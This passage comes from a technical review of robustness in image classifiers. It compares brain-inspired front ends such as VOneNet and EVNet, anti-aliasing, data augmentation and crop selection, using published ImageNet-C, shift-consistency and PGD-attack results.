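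However, one of the eight versions, a network with only the middle frequencies, reached 30.0% on corrupted images by itself, almost as high as the ensemble. The ensemble therefore mainly restored ten points of clean accuracy. The ensemble also needs eight times the computation, so an average of eight ordinary ResNet-18s is a fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, the V1 ensemble gains 5.6 points on corrupted images and loses 3.6 on clean ones.

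The results for cell types match the 2020 ablation. A front end with only simple cells did better on corrupted images than the standard mix of both, and one with only complex cells did worse than the plain ResNet-18.

Baidya and colleagues then tried to compress the ensemble into one network by distillation, in which a student network trains to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. Distillation barely changed the performance of a plain ResNet-18 or a standard VOneResNet-18. It did help a VOneResNet-18 without neuronal noise, which reached 57.8% accuracy on clean images and beat the ResNet-18 on corrupted ones by about three points, a relative gain of 13%. That is well under half of the ensemble's gain, but the distilled network takes no more compute to run than a single VOneNet.

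### Divisive normalization

A V1 neuron responds less when its neighbours are active too. Neuroscientists model this with divisive normalization, which divides each unit's response by a constant plus the pooled activity of the units around it. The VOneBlock leaves this step out. Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, added it to the V1 stage. Their network kept 99% of the standard network's clean accuracy and did 18% better, in relative terms, on corrupted images. Its responses to contrast and to stimuli outside a neuron's own patch of the image became more like V1's, but other response properties did not.

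The 18% figure comes from comparing the new network with a plain one, so it includes any contribution from the V1 filters alone. In the noise-free Tiny ImageNet studies, the filters alone gave ResNet-18 a relative gain of 8% to 10%.

*Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023), from a different group, found much less benefit. It added several components modelled on V1 to a network and tested them on Tiny ImageNet-C. Only normalization with tuned parameters raised the average accuracy, from 27.8% to 28.3%. Its largest gains were about one point each, on pixelation, elastic distortion, defocus blur and brightness. The network had little chance to adapt, because only its final classification layer was trained on Tiny ImageNet. In the VOneNet studies, the whole back end learns to use the front end's output, which may explain part of the difference.

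### Adding the retina

The retina and the LGN remove much of the information about overall brightness before a signal reaches V1. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) models this stage with a fixed RetinaBlock. The block can feed either an ordinary network directly or a VOneBlock. With a VOneBlock, the whole network is called an EVNet (early vision network).

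The block imitates two kinds of retinal cell. Midget cells carry colour and have small receptive fields (the region of the image a cell responds to). Parasol cells have larger receptive fields and do not carry colour. The image passes through up to three steps.

1. **Light adaptation** subtracts the average brightness of the surroundings from each pixel and divides by it: $x_{\mathrm{LA}} = (x-\bar x)/\bar x$. A pixel of 0.6 where the average is 0.4 becomes 0.5. If the light halves, the pixel is 0.3 and the average 0.2, and the result is still 0.5.
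2. **Difference-of-Gaussians filters** subtract a wide blur from a narrow one. At a distance $r$ from the centre, the weight is
$$w(r) = \exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{r_c^2}\right) - \frac{k_s}{k_c}\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{r_s^2}\right),$$
where $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the radii of the centre and the surround, and $k_s/k_c$ is the strength of the surround relative to the centre. The filter responds to spots and edges, and only weakly to even areas. Three midget channels compare colours (red with green, green with red, blue with yellow), and one parasol channel works on brightness alone.
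3. **Contrast normalization** divides each response by the local contrast. Only the parasol channel has this step:
$$x_{\mathrm{CN}} = \frac{x_{\mathrm{DoG}}}{c_{50} + \sqrt{x_{\mathrm{DoG}}^2 * w_{\mathrm{CN}}}},$$
where $x_{\mathrm{DoG}}$ is the output of the filter in step 2, the star stands for a convolution with a Gaussian $w_{\mathrm{CN}}$, and $c_{50}$ is a constant set to 0.3. A response of 0.6 among neighbours of the same strength becomes 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. If the contrast falls to a quarter, the response is 0.15/0.45 = 0.33, so it halves instead of falling to a quarter.

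Retinas have separate cells for light spots on dark and dark spots on light. The block does not compute these two responses separately, because subtracting one rectified response from the other gives back the signed response, $\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)=x$.

Piper and colleagues took the parameters from published measurements, left out all neuronal noise and trained four copies of each network on Tiny ImageNet.

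| Front end | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, corrupted | Relative gain | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, corrupted | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 22.0% | | 45.1% | 16.8% | |
| V1 block | 57.4% | 24.3% | 10.3% | 43.1% | 17.3% | 2.8% |
| Retinal block | 57.6% | 24.7% | 12.7% | 43.7% | 19.1% | 13.7% |
| Both | 55.7% | 26.0% | 18.1% | 43.6% | 20.4% | 20.7% |

The relative gains are as published and differ slightly from the ratios of the means. Clean accuracy falls by 0.4 to 2.3 points, with the largest drop in the ResNet-18 with both blocks.

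The retinal block helped both back ends by a similar amount, while the V1 block did little for VGG-16. The combination improved ResNet-18 by slightly more points than VGG-16 (3.9 against 3.6). VGG-16's relative gain was larger only because its baseline is so low.

### Fitting EVNet to the LGN

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, rebuilt the design for full-size ImageNet. Their SubcorticalBlock has the same three steps, now with contrast normalization and neuronal noise in every channel. It models the LGN's parvocellular (P) cells, which have small receptive fields and carry colour, and its magnocellular (M) cells, which have large receptive fields and don't carry colour.

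Published models of the LGN differ too much for their parameters to be combined. Piper and colleagues therefore tuned the block until its units behaved like recorded cells in simulated experiments. They showed each unit drifting striped patterns of varying stripe width, size and contrast, as physiologists do with monkeys, and derived six properties from its responses. An automatic search then minimised

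$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{6}\left[\log_2\left(\frac{R_i}{\bar r_i}\right)\right]^2,$$

where $R_i$ is the block's value for property $i$ and $\bar r_i$ is the average value in the recordings. The logarithm penalises a value twice too large as much as one half the right size. The search tried 640 parameter settings for each cell type.

| Property | P cells, recorded | P cells, fitted | M cells, recorded | M cells, fitted |
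|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre radius (degrees) | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Surround radius (degrees) | 0.279 | 0.289 | 0.602 | 0.620 |
| Excitation radius (degrees) | 0.236 | 0.094 | 0.289 | 0.125 |
| Inhibition radius (degrees) | 0.564 | 0.226 | 0.869 | 0.609 |
| Suppression index | 0.808 | 0.710 | 0.719 | 0.610 |
| Saturation index | 0.095 | 0.200 | 0.365 | 0.410 |

The suppression index measures how much a cell's response drops when the pattern outgrows the cell's preferred size, and the saturation index measures how much the response levels off at high contrast. The block matches the centre and surround radii to within 4%, but its excitation radii are less than half the recorded ones. For P cells, all three contrast normalization parameters ended at the upper limit of the search range, so a better fit may lie outside it. The block also has only four channels and models only the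 average cell of each type.

For light adaptation, the search widened the neighbourhood until it covered nearly the whole image, so the final version uses one average per image.

At 32 pixels per degree, the P cells' fitted centre filter is a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.06 pixels, close to the 1 pixel of Zhang's Bin-5 anti-aliasing filter. The front end blurs the photograph before any other step that depends on fine detail, which should help with noise for the same reason that BlurPool does.

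In the VOneBlock that follows, the filters now reach 8 cycles per degree instead of 5.6, and the noise imitates spike counts over 50 milliseconds instead of 25. A unit fires 0.655 spikes on average over the longer window. The noise variance equals this mean, so its standard deviation is 1.2 times the mean response, compared with 1.8 times before. This milder noise may be one reason the team's new VOneNet reached 72.9% on clean images, 1.2 points above the 2020 version. EVNet adds part of the noise in the SubcorticalBlock and the rest in the VOneBlock, scaled so that the total variance still equals the mean.

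### EVNet on ImageNet

Piper and colleagues trained three copies each of a ResNet-50, their VOneNet and the EVNet on ImageNet for 50 epochs. They tested them on ImageNet-C, on 12 PGD attacks and on five sets of images in unfamiliar styles. The Robustness Score is the mean of these three results. They also trained versions with PRIME, which applies random combinations of colour, spatial and frequency changes to training images. For comparison, they included an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from another group.

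| ResNet-50 | Clean | ImageNet-C | Unfamiliar styles | 12 attacks | Robustness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4% | 39.1% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 26.8% |
| VOneNet | 72.9% | 40.4% | 37.1% | 26.1% | 34.5% |
| EVNet | 70.4% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 28.3% | 36.1% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.5% | 39.5% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| PRIME | 76.0% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 14.3% | 36.5% |
| VOneNet and PRIME | 74.0% | 53.4% | 44.3% | 28.7% | 42.1% |
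| EVNet and PRIME | 72.0% | 53.2% | 44.2% | 30.7% | 42.7% |

The paper's "9.3%" improvement over the ordinary network is a difference of 9.3 points in the Robustness Score. More than two thirds of it comes from the attacks, where EVNet gains 20 points. EVNet also gains about 5 points on unfamiliar styles and about 3 on corruptions, but loses 5 points of clean accuracy. BlurPool's gain on the corruptions in ImageNet-C was nearly as large, with no loss of clean accuracy.

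The corruption results differ by category. (The overall means add up only if brightness counts as a digital corruption, so "weather" here means snow, frost and fog.)

| ResNet-50 | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.2% | 34.6% | 36.1% | 49.5% |
| VOneNet | 35.9% | 34.8% | 32.6% | 52.2% |
| EVNet | 39.6% | 37.5% | 30.6% | 53.5% |

EVNet gains 10 points on noise and 3 on blur, where VOneNet had gained almost nothing. But it loses 5.5 points on weather, more than VOneNet does, even though light adaptation and contrast normalization should help with fog.

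Neuronal noise is the likely cause, as it was for VOneNet. The noise-free EVNet of 2024 improved on fog, from 20.7% to 25.3% on Tiny ImageNet, but Piper and colleagues trained no ImageNet version without any noise, so this explanation remains untested. The fitted normalization is also weak in P cells, where $c_{50}$ is 1.0. In the earlier example, cutting contrast to a quarter would reduce a P cell's response to about 35% of its former value and an M cell's to about 50%.

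More than half of EVNet's gain on unfamiliar styles comes from ImageNet-Drawing, where it scores 33.9% and the ordinary network 20.9%. A program makes that set by turning validation photographs into coloured-pencil drawings. The cartoon set, on which EVNet gains 5.9 points, is also made by a program. EVNet gains only 2.7 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of real artwork and other renditions, and loses 0.6 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches.

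EVNet's advantage over VOneNet under attack is largest at medium strength. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255, EVNet keeps 38.8% accuracy and VOneNet 30.4%. At the smallest budgets, the two are about equal. At 4/255, EVNet's accuracy falls to 3.0%, so it shares VOneNet's main weakness. Averaging 64 gradients per step instead of ten hardly changed the result, but Piper and colleagues tested only PGD attacks.

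### Shape bias

People recognise objects mostly by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Researchers measure this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that name the shape, among answers that name either the shape or the texture.

Shape bias rose from 18.8% in the ordinary ResNet-50 to 31.6% in VOneNet and 48.9% in EVNet. This is the largest change in any of EVNet's measures except accuracy under attack, and EVNet was not trained for shape bias. Shape bias is less useful as a sign of robustness. When Piper and colleagues removed light adaptation, shape bias rose to 70.0%, while accuracy on corruptions and unfamiliar styles fell slightly. When they removed the P cells, it rose to 77.8%, and the network became much worse at almost everything else.

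### Which parts of EVNet matter

Piper and colleagues removed the parts of the front end one at a time and trained each version twice. The attack score in this experiment covers only the six weakest attacks, so it is higher than in the main comparison.

| Version of EVNet | Clean | ImageNet-C | Unfamiliar styles | Six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 70.5% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 53.8% |
| No P cells | 60.7% | 34.9% | 33.6% | 46.7% |
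| No M cells | 70.3% | 42.2% | 38.2% | 54.0% |
| No light adaptation | 69.8% | 40.4% | 37.4% | 55.1% |
| No contrast normalization | 70.7% | 41.7% | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No noise in the SubcorticalBlock | 72.6% | 41.9% | 37.4% | 48.5% |
| No VOneBlock | 71.6% | 42.7% | 38.2% | 51.8% |

Only the P cells are indispensable, which is unsurprising because they carry all the colour and most of the fine detail. The M cells and contrast normalization can go without any loss. Noise helps against attacks and costs clean accuracy, as in VOneNet. (The version without subcortical noise has more noise in its VOneBlock to compensate.)

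On ImageNet, the VOneBlock, a 512-channel model of V1, adds almost nothing to robustness when the LGN model is in place. Removing it improves accuracy on clean and corrupted images and lowers accuracy under attack by two points. On Tiny ImageNet, adding the V1 block to the retinal block had raised ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 24.7% to 26.0%. The claim that the two blocks' gains add up therefore did not hold on ImageNet, at least for corruptions.

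The ablations also show that a closer match to V1 does not always come with more robustness. Brain-Score, a platform that compares networks with neural recordings, rates how closely a network's units match V1 on 22 response properties, such as preferred stripe width. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.637, VOneNet 0.754 and EVNet 0.826, and robustness rises in the same order. But removing the M cells or contrast normalization from EVNet lowers the score to about 0.77 and leaves robustness unchanged. Removing the P cells raises the score to 0.845 and lowers accuracy on corrupted images by seven points. On a second measure, how well the network predicts the activity of individual V1 neurons, EVNet does slightly worse than VOneNet (0.364 against 0.375).

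### Strong data augmentation

PRIME alone raises the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 13.5 points on ImageNet-C and slightly improves its clean accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours PRIME because its networks trained for 50 more epochs, but its gain is much larger than EVNet's 3 points.

Adding EVNet to PRIME raises the Robustness Score by 6.2 points over PRIME alone, and almost nine tenths of this gain comes from greater robustness to attacks. The front end adds 0.6 points on ImageNet-C and 1.4 on unfamiliar styles, while clean accuracy drops by 4. The gains from the two methods partly overlap, although Piper and colleagues call them additive. EVNet alone gives 9.3 points and PRIME alone 9.7, but together they give 15.9 rather than 19.0. For corruptions, augmentation seems to provide nearly all the benefit of the front end. It doesn't under attack, where the combination comes close to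 adversarial training (30.7% against 31.3%) with much higher clean accuracy.

The subcortical stage adds little once PRIME is in use. EVNet scores 0.6 points above VOneNet overall, is no better on corruptions or unfamiliar styles, and loses 2 more points on clean images.

### From small images to ImageNet, and from one back end to another

The average gain on corruptions was similar in percentage points on the two datasets, at 3.9 for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet and about 3 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The relative gain fell from 18.1% to 7% or 8%, because the ImageNet networks start from a much higher accuracy. The drop in accuracy on clean images grew from 2.3 points to 5.0. Some of that increase probably comes from the neuronal noise, which the Tiny ImageNet version didn't have.

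Piper and colleagues also put the new front end before two smaller networks, EfficientNet-B0 and CORnet-Z, a compact model from the CORnet-S family. Each entry gives accuracy without the front end, then with it.

| Back end | Clean | ImageNet-C | Unfamiliar styles | Six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% → 70.4% | 39.1% → 41.9% | 33.3% → 38.1% | 16.4% → 53.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 68.1% → 61.4% | 30.3% → 34.1% | 28.9% → 33.5% | 20.9% → 45.6% |
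| CORnet-Z | 53.2% → 44.7% | 18.0% → 21.3% | 19.5% → 21.1% | 17.6% → 31.1% |

The gain on corruptions is again 3 to 4 points for every network. The back end mainly affects the loss on clean images, which is 5.0 points for ResNet-50, 6.7 for EfficientNet-B0 and 8.5 for CORnet-Z. The gain under attack is largest for ResNet-50 and smallest for CORnet-Z. All three networks improve on noise and get worse on weather.

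Piper and colleagues offer two explanations. An automatic search tuned EfficientNet's design to ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the network may perform poorly on input that looks different. CORnet-Z is small and has few redundant features, so it has less room to adapt to a fixed front end. Both explanations are plausible but untested. Neuronal noise may add to the problem, because a small network has less capacity to combine many noisy units.

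The front ends also differed. EfficientNet-B0 takes 32 input channels and ResNet-50 takes 64, so EfficientNet-B0's VOneBlock has half as many channels and samples the image twice as finely. In the 2024 study, the V1 block replaced the first convolution, normalization and pooling of ResNet-18, but only the first convolution and ReLU of VGG-16. The V1 block gave 10.3% with ResNet-18 and 2.8% with VGG-16, and some of that difference may come from what it replaced.

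The EfficientNet-B0 baseline was also weak, reaching 68.1% accuracy on clean images after 50 epochs, while Vasconcelos and colleagues trained the same design to 76.4%. A front end may look less useful and reduce clean accuracy more when the network is trained fully.

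## Do the gains hold with larger backbones and more data?

Zhang, Dapello and most of the other researchers above trained networks about the size of ResNet-50 from scratch on at most 1.2 million photographs. Classifiers used in practice are often larger, trained on heavily distorted images, or pretrained on a much bigger collection. An architectural change could add less to these classifiers because the plain network is already better, or because image augmentation already provides the same robustness. A large pretrained network without the change could also outperform a small network with it.

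### Anti-aliasing on top of a strong training recipe

Lee, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network*, combined many published improvements in a single ResNet-50 and measured the effect of each addition. Their training methods include Mixup (training on blends of two photographs), DropBlock (switching off random regions of the feature maps), and distillation from a much larger network. They added anti-aliasing near the end, when the network was already strong without it.

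| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE | mFR | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 76.87% | 75.55 | 56.55 | 536 |
| Improved ResNet-50 without anti-aliasing | 82.44% | 55.20 | 37.24 | 359 |
| The same with anti-aliasing | 82.69% | 54.12 | 36.81 | 312 |
| The same with anti-aliasing and AutoAugment | 82.78% | 48.89 | 32.31 | 312 |
| ResNet-152 with all of these | 84.19% | 43.27 | 29.34 | 143 |

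Anti-aliasing lowered mCE by 1.1 points here, compared with 2.7 for a filter of the same width in Zhang's ordinary ResNet-50. It lowered mFR by only 0.4 points, compared with 6.1 in Zhang's network.

Not all of this drop is due to the better recipe. Zhang blurred after the max-pooling step and in both branches of each block that halves the resolution, while Lee and colleagues blurred only the strided convolutions in the main branch. They chose this placement after comparing clean accuracy and speed in an ordinary ResNet-50. Blurring everywhere gave 76.83% at 456 images per second, and blurring only the strided convolutions gave 76.67% at 519. They didn't compare the placements on mCE or mFR, so a fuller blur might have kept more of the robustness gain.

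Their baseline already had some anti-aliasing because it uses ResNet-D, a variant that averages neighbouring values before the strided step in the skip connection. This amounts to a Rect-2 blur at the point that Vasconcelos and colleagues found most vulnerable. On its own, however, ResNet-D didn't make the network more robust. It raised clean accuracy by half a point, but mCE stayed at about 75.6 and mFR rose from 56.6 to 58.2. ResNet-D also changes two other things, so these results can't be attributed to the averaging step alone, but they weaken the idea that any blur in that position helps.

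Some of the 1.1-point drop in mCE reflects the 0.25-point gain in clean accuracy. If mCE falls with clean accuracy at the rate seen between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, that gain accounts for 0.3 points. Lee and colleagues also trained a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-152 with most of the same recipe. Between those two, mCE fell by 3.2 points for each point of accuracy, and at that rate the gain would account for 0.8 points. That leaves 0.3 to 0.8 points specific to corrupted images, based on one training run per network.

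For the same loss of speed, anti-aliasing lowered mCE no more than adding layers did. Moving from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152 under the strong recipe lowered mCE by 2.3 points and throughput by 29%. Anti-aliasing lowered mCE by 1.1 points and throughput by 13%. Both come to about 0.8 points per 10% of throughput lost.

AutoAugment, which distorts the training images with combinations of operations chosen by an automatic search, lowered mCE by another 5.2 points without slowing the network. Its operations include changes of brightness and contrast, which are also ImageNet-C corruptions, so the comparison somewhat favors it. Lee and colleagues never trained the network with AutoAugment but without anti-aliasing, and they trained the full ResNet-152 only with the blur. Their results therefore show that anti-aliasing still lowers mCE by about a point when combined with Mixup, DropBlock and distillation,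 but not whether it does so with AutoAugment or in a deeper network. The closest evidence on augmentation is from Vasconcelos and colleagues. Their filters still gained 1.9 points on top of RandAugment, but better clean accuracy could explain nearly all of that gain.

Anti-aliasing also helped little when the network was transferred to other tasks. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the network on food photographs, anti-aliasing lowered the average error on corrupted photographs from 57.2% to 56.7%. When they used the network to find matching product photographs, the share of searches with a correct first result fell from 85.2% to 85.1% with anti-aliasing.

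### Larger networks with and without the blur

The timm library, a collection of pretrained image models that Ross Wightman maintains, includes several large anti-aliased ResNets. Hugging Face's *Model card for seresnextaa101d_32x8d.sw_in12k_ft_in1k_288* lists clean accuracy and speed for about 200 ResNet variants. Each model's name includes its training recipe, so readers can find a few pairs of networks that differ mainly in the anti-aliasing blur.

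| Network and recipe | Image width | Plain | Anti-aliased | Images per second, plain | Images per second, anti-aliased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, "bt" | 224 | 78.46% | 79.31% | 3,454 | 2,524 |
| ResNet-50, "a1h" | 224 | 80.67% | 80.63% | 3,452 | 3,034 |
| SE-ResNeXt-101, "ah" | 288 | 84.36% | 84.57% | 595 | 557 |

With the weaker "bt" recipe, the blur adds 0.85 points of clean accuracy, about what Zhang reported for ResNet-50. With the stronger "a1h" recipe, it adds nothing. SE-ResNeXt-101, which has about 94 million weights, nearly four times as many as ResNet-50, gains 0.2 points. The "bt" network uses a different anti-aliasing layer from the other two, and one run per network can't establish a difference of 0.2 points. The pairs still suggest that a better recipe removes most of the blur's clean-accuracy gain.

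The most accurate network in the list is an anti-aliased SE-ResNeXt-101, but its accuracy isn't evidence that the blur helps. It reaches 86.51% on images 288 pixels wide after pretraining on ImageNet-12k, a larger collection with about 12,000 categories. The same architecture trained only on ImageNet reaches 84.57%, so the extra data and the different training recipe together add 1.9 points, about nine times the gain from the blur in the matched pair. The list has no plain version of any network pretrained on ImageNet-12k, so it can't show what the blur contributes at that scale. It also has no results for consistency or ImageNet-C, where the blur should matter more than for clean accuracy.

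### What random crops can teach

Zhang's test on CIFAR-10 suggested that training on shifted images and adding a blur have similar effects. *Generalization to translation shifts* (Gunasekar, 2022) examines this with more kinds of network, comparing an ordinary ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 with BlurPool, CaiT (a vision transformer) and ResMLP, which has neither convolutions nor attention and so has the fewest built-in assumptions about images.

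Gunasekar placed each 32-pixel CIFAR image in the centre of a 48-pixel frame filled with the average colour, enlarged the result to 224 pixels, and trained the networks on these centred images for 1,600 epochs. At test time the image could be anywhere in the frame, up to eight pixels from the centre in each direction. This tests large shifts without cropping the image or changing its scale.

The networks were trained with four levels of augmentation. The basic level mirrors images at random and shifts them by up to four pixels. The advanced level adds RandAugment, Mixup and random erasing, which blanks out part of the image. A fourth level keeps the advanced distortions but leaves out everything that moves the image. The table gives accuracy on centred test images.

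| Dataset and augmentation | ResNet-18 | Anti-aliased ResNet-18 | CaiT | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 90.85% | 92.55% | 77.58% | 79.99% |
| CIFAR-10, advanced without shifts | 96.35% | 96.98% | 95.09% | 91.90% |
| CIFAR-10, basic | 96.10% | 95.63% | 87.69% | 87.73% |
| CIFAR-10, advanced | 97.74% | 97.77% | 97.25% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 67.62% | 70.37% | 43.43% | 52.79% |
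| CIFAR-100, advanced without shifts | 74.56% | 77.62% | 77.74% | 65.43% |
| CIFAR-100, basic | 78.68% | 78.20% | 57.62% | 60.52% |
| CIFAR-100, advanced | 82.98% | 81.54% | 82.46% | 78.63% |

The blur raises accuracy by 0.6 to 3.1 points whenever the training images don't contain shifts, but leaves it unchanged or lowers it by up to 1.4 points whenever they do. The other distortions affect this pattern much less, so the benefit of the blur seems to overlap specifically with that of training on shifted images.

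The results on shifted test images are similar. Without augmentation, the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-18 fell from 90.9% at the centre of the frame to 81.8% at the worst position. The anti-aliased version lost less accuracy, while CaiT and ResMLP lost far more than either ResNet. Basic augmentation made the ResNets almost perfectly robust to shifts of eight pixels, twice as large as any in training. Even training with random shifts of a single pixel was nearly enough. CaiT needed advanced augmentation to get close to the ResNets, and ResMLP was still somewhat less robust with it.

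Gunasekar also found a cause of shift sensitivity other than aliasing. Batch normalisation rescales values with statistics stored during training, and these no longer fit once the images have shifted. Replacing it with group normalisation, which computes the statistics separately for each image, reduced the loss at the worst position from 9.0 points to 3.5.

These experiments are weaker evidence about aliasing than they look. Enlarging a 48-pixel frame to 224 pixels produces a smooth image with almost no fine detail, so the first downsampling steps have little to alias. The score is average accuracy at each position, which can stay the same while many individual predictions change. If a shift turns 3% of the images from right to wrong and another 3% from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged although at least 6% of the predictions have changed. Gunasekar chose this measure as closer to what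 a user cares about, and restricted the study to small datasets because the number of training runs made full ImageNet impractical. Gunasekar adds that on extremely large datasets, robustness may come from dataset size rather than architecture.

### One-pixel shifts after web-scale training

Shifman and Weiss tested that suggestion on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They resized each one to 256 pixels and shifted the crop by moving a 224-pixel window across it. They kept only photographs in which the object stays in view wherever the window is. The networks include open-CLIP, trained on 2 billion image-caption pairs, and DINOv2. Two ConvNeXts and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet serve as baselines, and the Alias-Free Convnet is included as a network with invariance built in.

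| Network | Accuracy | Same class, random one-pixel shift | Same class, worst one-pixel shift | Same class, worst shift up to nine pixels | Same nearest neighbour, worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 69.8% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 96.1% | 89.8% | 75.2% | 59.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 65.6% |
| open-CLIP | 69.3% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 65.3% | 57.0% |
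| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| Alias-Free Convnet | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 87.7% | 89.8% |

Larger backbones are much more stable under small shifts, even with the same training data. ConvNeXt-L and ConvNeXt-T were both trained on ImageNet, but ConvNeXt-L has about seven times as many weights, and a random one-pixel shift changes its prediction about half as often (2.1% of the time against 3.9%). The amount of training data seems to matter less. Open-CLIP, trained on 2 billion pairs, is only as stable as ResNet-50, and DINOv2 is no more stable than ConvNeXt-L.

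The models in that comparison differ in architecture as well as training data, because open-CLIP and DINOv2 are vision transformers and the ConvNeXts are CNNs. Among the transformers, large-scale training did help. Under the worst one-pixel shift, DINOv2 kept the same nearest neighbour for 62% of the photographs, compared with 37% for a plain vision transformer trained on ImageNet. open-CLIP's predictions also come from each photograph's nearest labelled neighbours instead of a trained classifier, which may make them less stable than the other models' predictions.

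The Alias-Free Convnet is based on ConvNeXt-T, so those two rows are close to a matched pair. Its alias-free operations reduce how often the predicted class changes under random one-pixel shifts from 3.9% to about 1%, a lower rate than any of the larger networks achieve. The difference is much greater for the internal representation. Under the worst one-pixel shift, the nearest neighbour changes for 41% of photographs with ConvNeXt-T, 34% with ConvNeXt-L and 10% with the Alias-Free Convnet. The Alias-Free Convnet does better even though its guarantee covers only cyclic shifts and so doesn't apply to this test.

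The advantage in consistency over larger networks narrows as the shifts grow. For random shifts of nine pixels, the Alias-Free Convnet gives the same prediction 96.6% of the time and ConvNeXt-L 96.3%. Most of the disturbance at that distance probably comes from what enters and leaves the frame, which filtering cannot prevent. ConvNeXt-L is also 8.6 points more accurate, though its representations are less stable. The alias-free operations made ConvNeXt-T more than six times slower in Michaeli and colleagues' tests, so a user with that much computation available could choose ConvNeXt-L instead.

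A change of nearest neighbour often has no practical effect. Many pictures of the same category are nearly as similar to the photograph as its nearest neighbour, so a tiny change in the representation can be enough to replace one picture of a golf ball with another. Such changes matter for systems that retrieve images or compare video frames, which use the representation directly. For a classifier, the relevant columns are those on changes of class, where Shifman and Weiss note that a network's accuracy contributes to its score. DINOv2's worst-case consistency was lower on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for classifiers, than on ordinary photographs.

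### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss also propose a way to make any pretrained network more consistent without retraining it. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, scores every 140-pixel square within the 224-pixel image and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. When the image shifts by a pixel, nearly all the squares are still there, in slightly different places, and the same one usually scores highest. Adaptive polyphase sampling applies the same principle to sampling grids instead of whole crops.

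The score doesn't have to find the object. A dot product with a fixed pattern of random numbers, followed by a modulo operation, works about as well as a filter that looks for blobs. The choice fails only if the winning square lies so near the edge that a shift pushes it out of the frame, or if a new square with a higher score comes in. If the highest score is equally likely to occur anywhere, the probability that every shift of up to $\Delta$ pixels leads to the same choice is at least

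$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the width of the image and $k$ the width of the square. For $n = 224$, $k = 140$ and one-pixel shifts, this is $(83/87)^2$, or 91%. For nine-pixel shifts it falls to $(67/103)^2$, or 42%.

Measured consistency was higher than this bound, because a good network often gives two different crops the same label. With the random score, DINOv2 gave 98.7% of photographs the same class under the worst one-pixel shift, up from 93.5%, and 94.7% kept the same nearest neighbour, up from 62.4%. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points, since the network sees less of each photograph. Both consistency scores are higher than the Alias-Free Convnet's, and accuracy is almost eight points higher.

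For cyclic shifts, the method can include squares that wrap round the edges. The set of candidates is then identical for every shift, so consistency is 100%, and DINOv2's accuracy on the full validation set was 83.9% with the method against 84.1% without it. (Shifman and Weiss list 82.11% for the Alias-Free Convnet in this comparison, which is the figure that Michaeli and colleagues report for ConvNeXt with APS. They report 81.04% for the alias-free network.)

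Crop selection handles only whole-pixel shifts, because a fractional shift changes the values in every square, and it has no obvious benefit for noise, blur or fog. But for whole-pixel shifts, it gives a very large pretrained model most of the stability that an alias-free architecture would, which weakens the practical case for redesigning the network.

### Corruptions and pretrained vision-language models

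Consistency under shifts is only part of robustness. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, three models trained on paired images and text. Their tool, DeepBench, uses a language model to choose suitable corruptions from a fixed list, based on a description of a setting such as satellite images or factory inspection. They tested the models in six settings without fine-tuning, and measured accuracy and how often a corruption changed the predicted label.

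CLIP was the most robust overall and ALIGN the least, even though ALIGN learned from more than 1 billion image-text pairs and CLIP from 400 million. ALIGN's pairs are also noisier, and its image encoder is a CNN while CLIP's is a transformer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

Larger CLIP models and those with smaller patches were more robust. Smaller patches sample the image more finely, which reduces aliasing at the first step, so this result is compatible with a structural explanation. They also give the network more tokens, which could help for other reasons. The best version was a large transformer with 14-pixel patches and QuickGELU, a smooth activation function. OpenAI's original CLIP weights use QuickGELU, so versions with and without it may also differ in their training data.

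These corruptions differ from those in ImageNet-C, so the scores can't be compared with the mCE figures for BlurPool or VOneNet. Lee and colleagues' results for ordinary networks allow a rough comparison on ImageNet-C. Replacing a plain ResNet-50 with a plain ResNet-152 lowered mCE from 75.6 to 69.0, and training the ResNet-152 with Mixup, DropBlock and distillation lowered it to 55.0. By comparison, Zhang's best BlurPool network improved mCE by 3.0 points.

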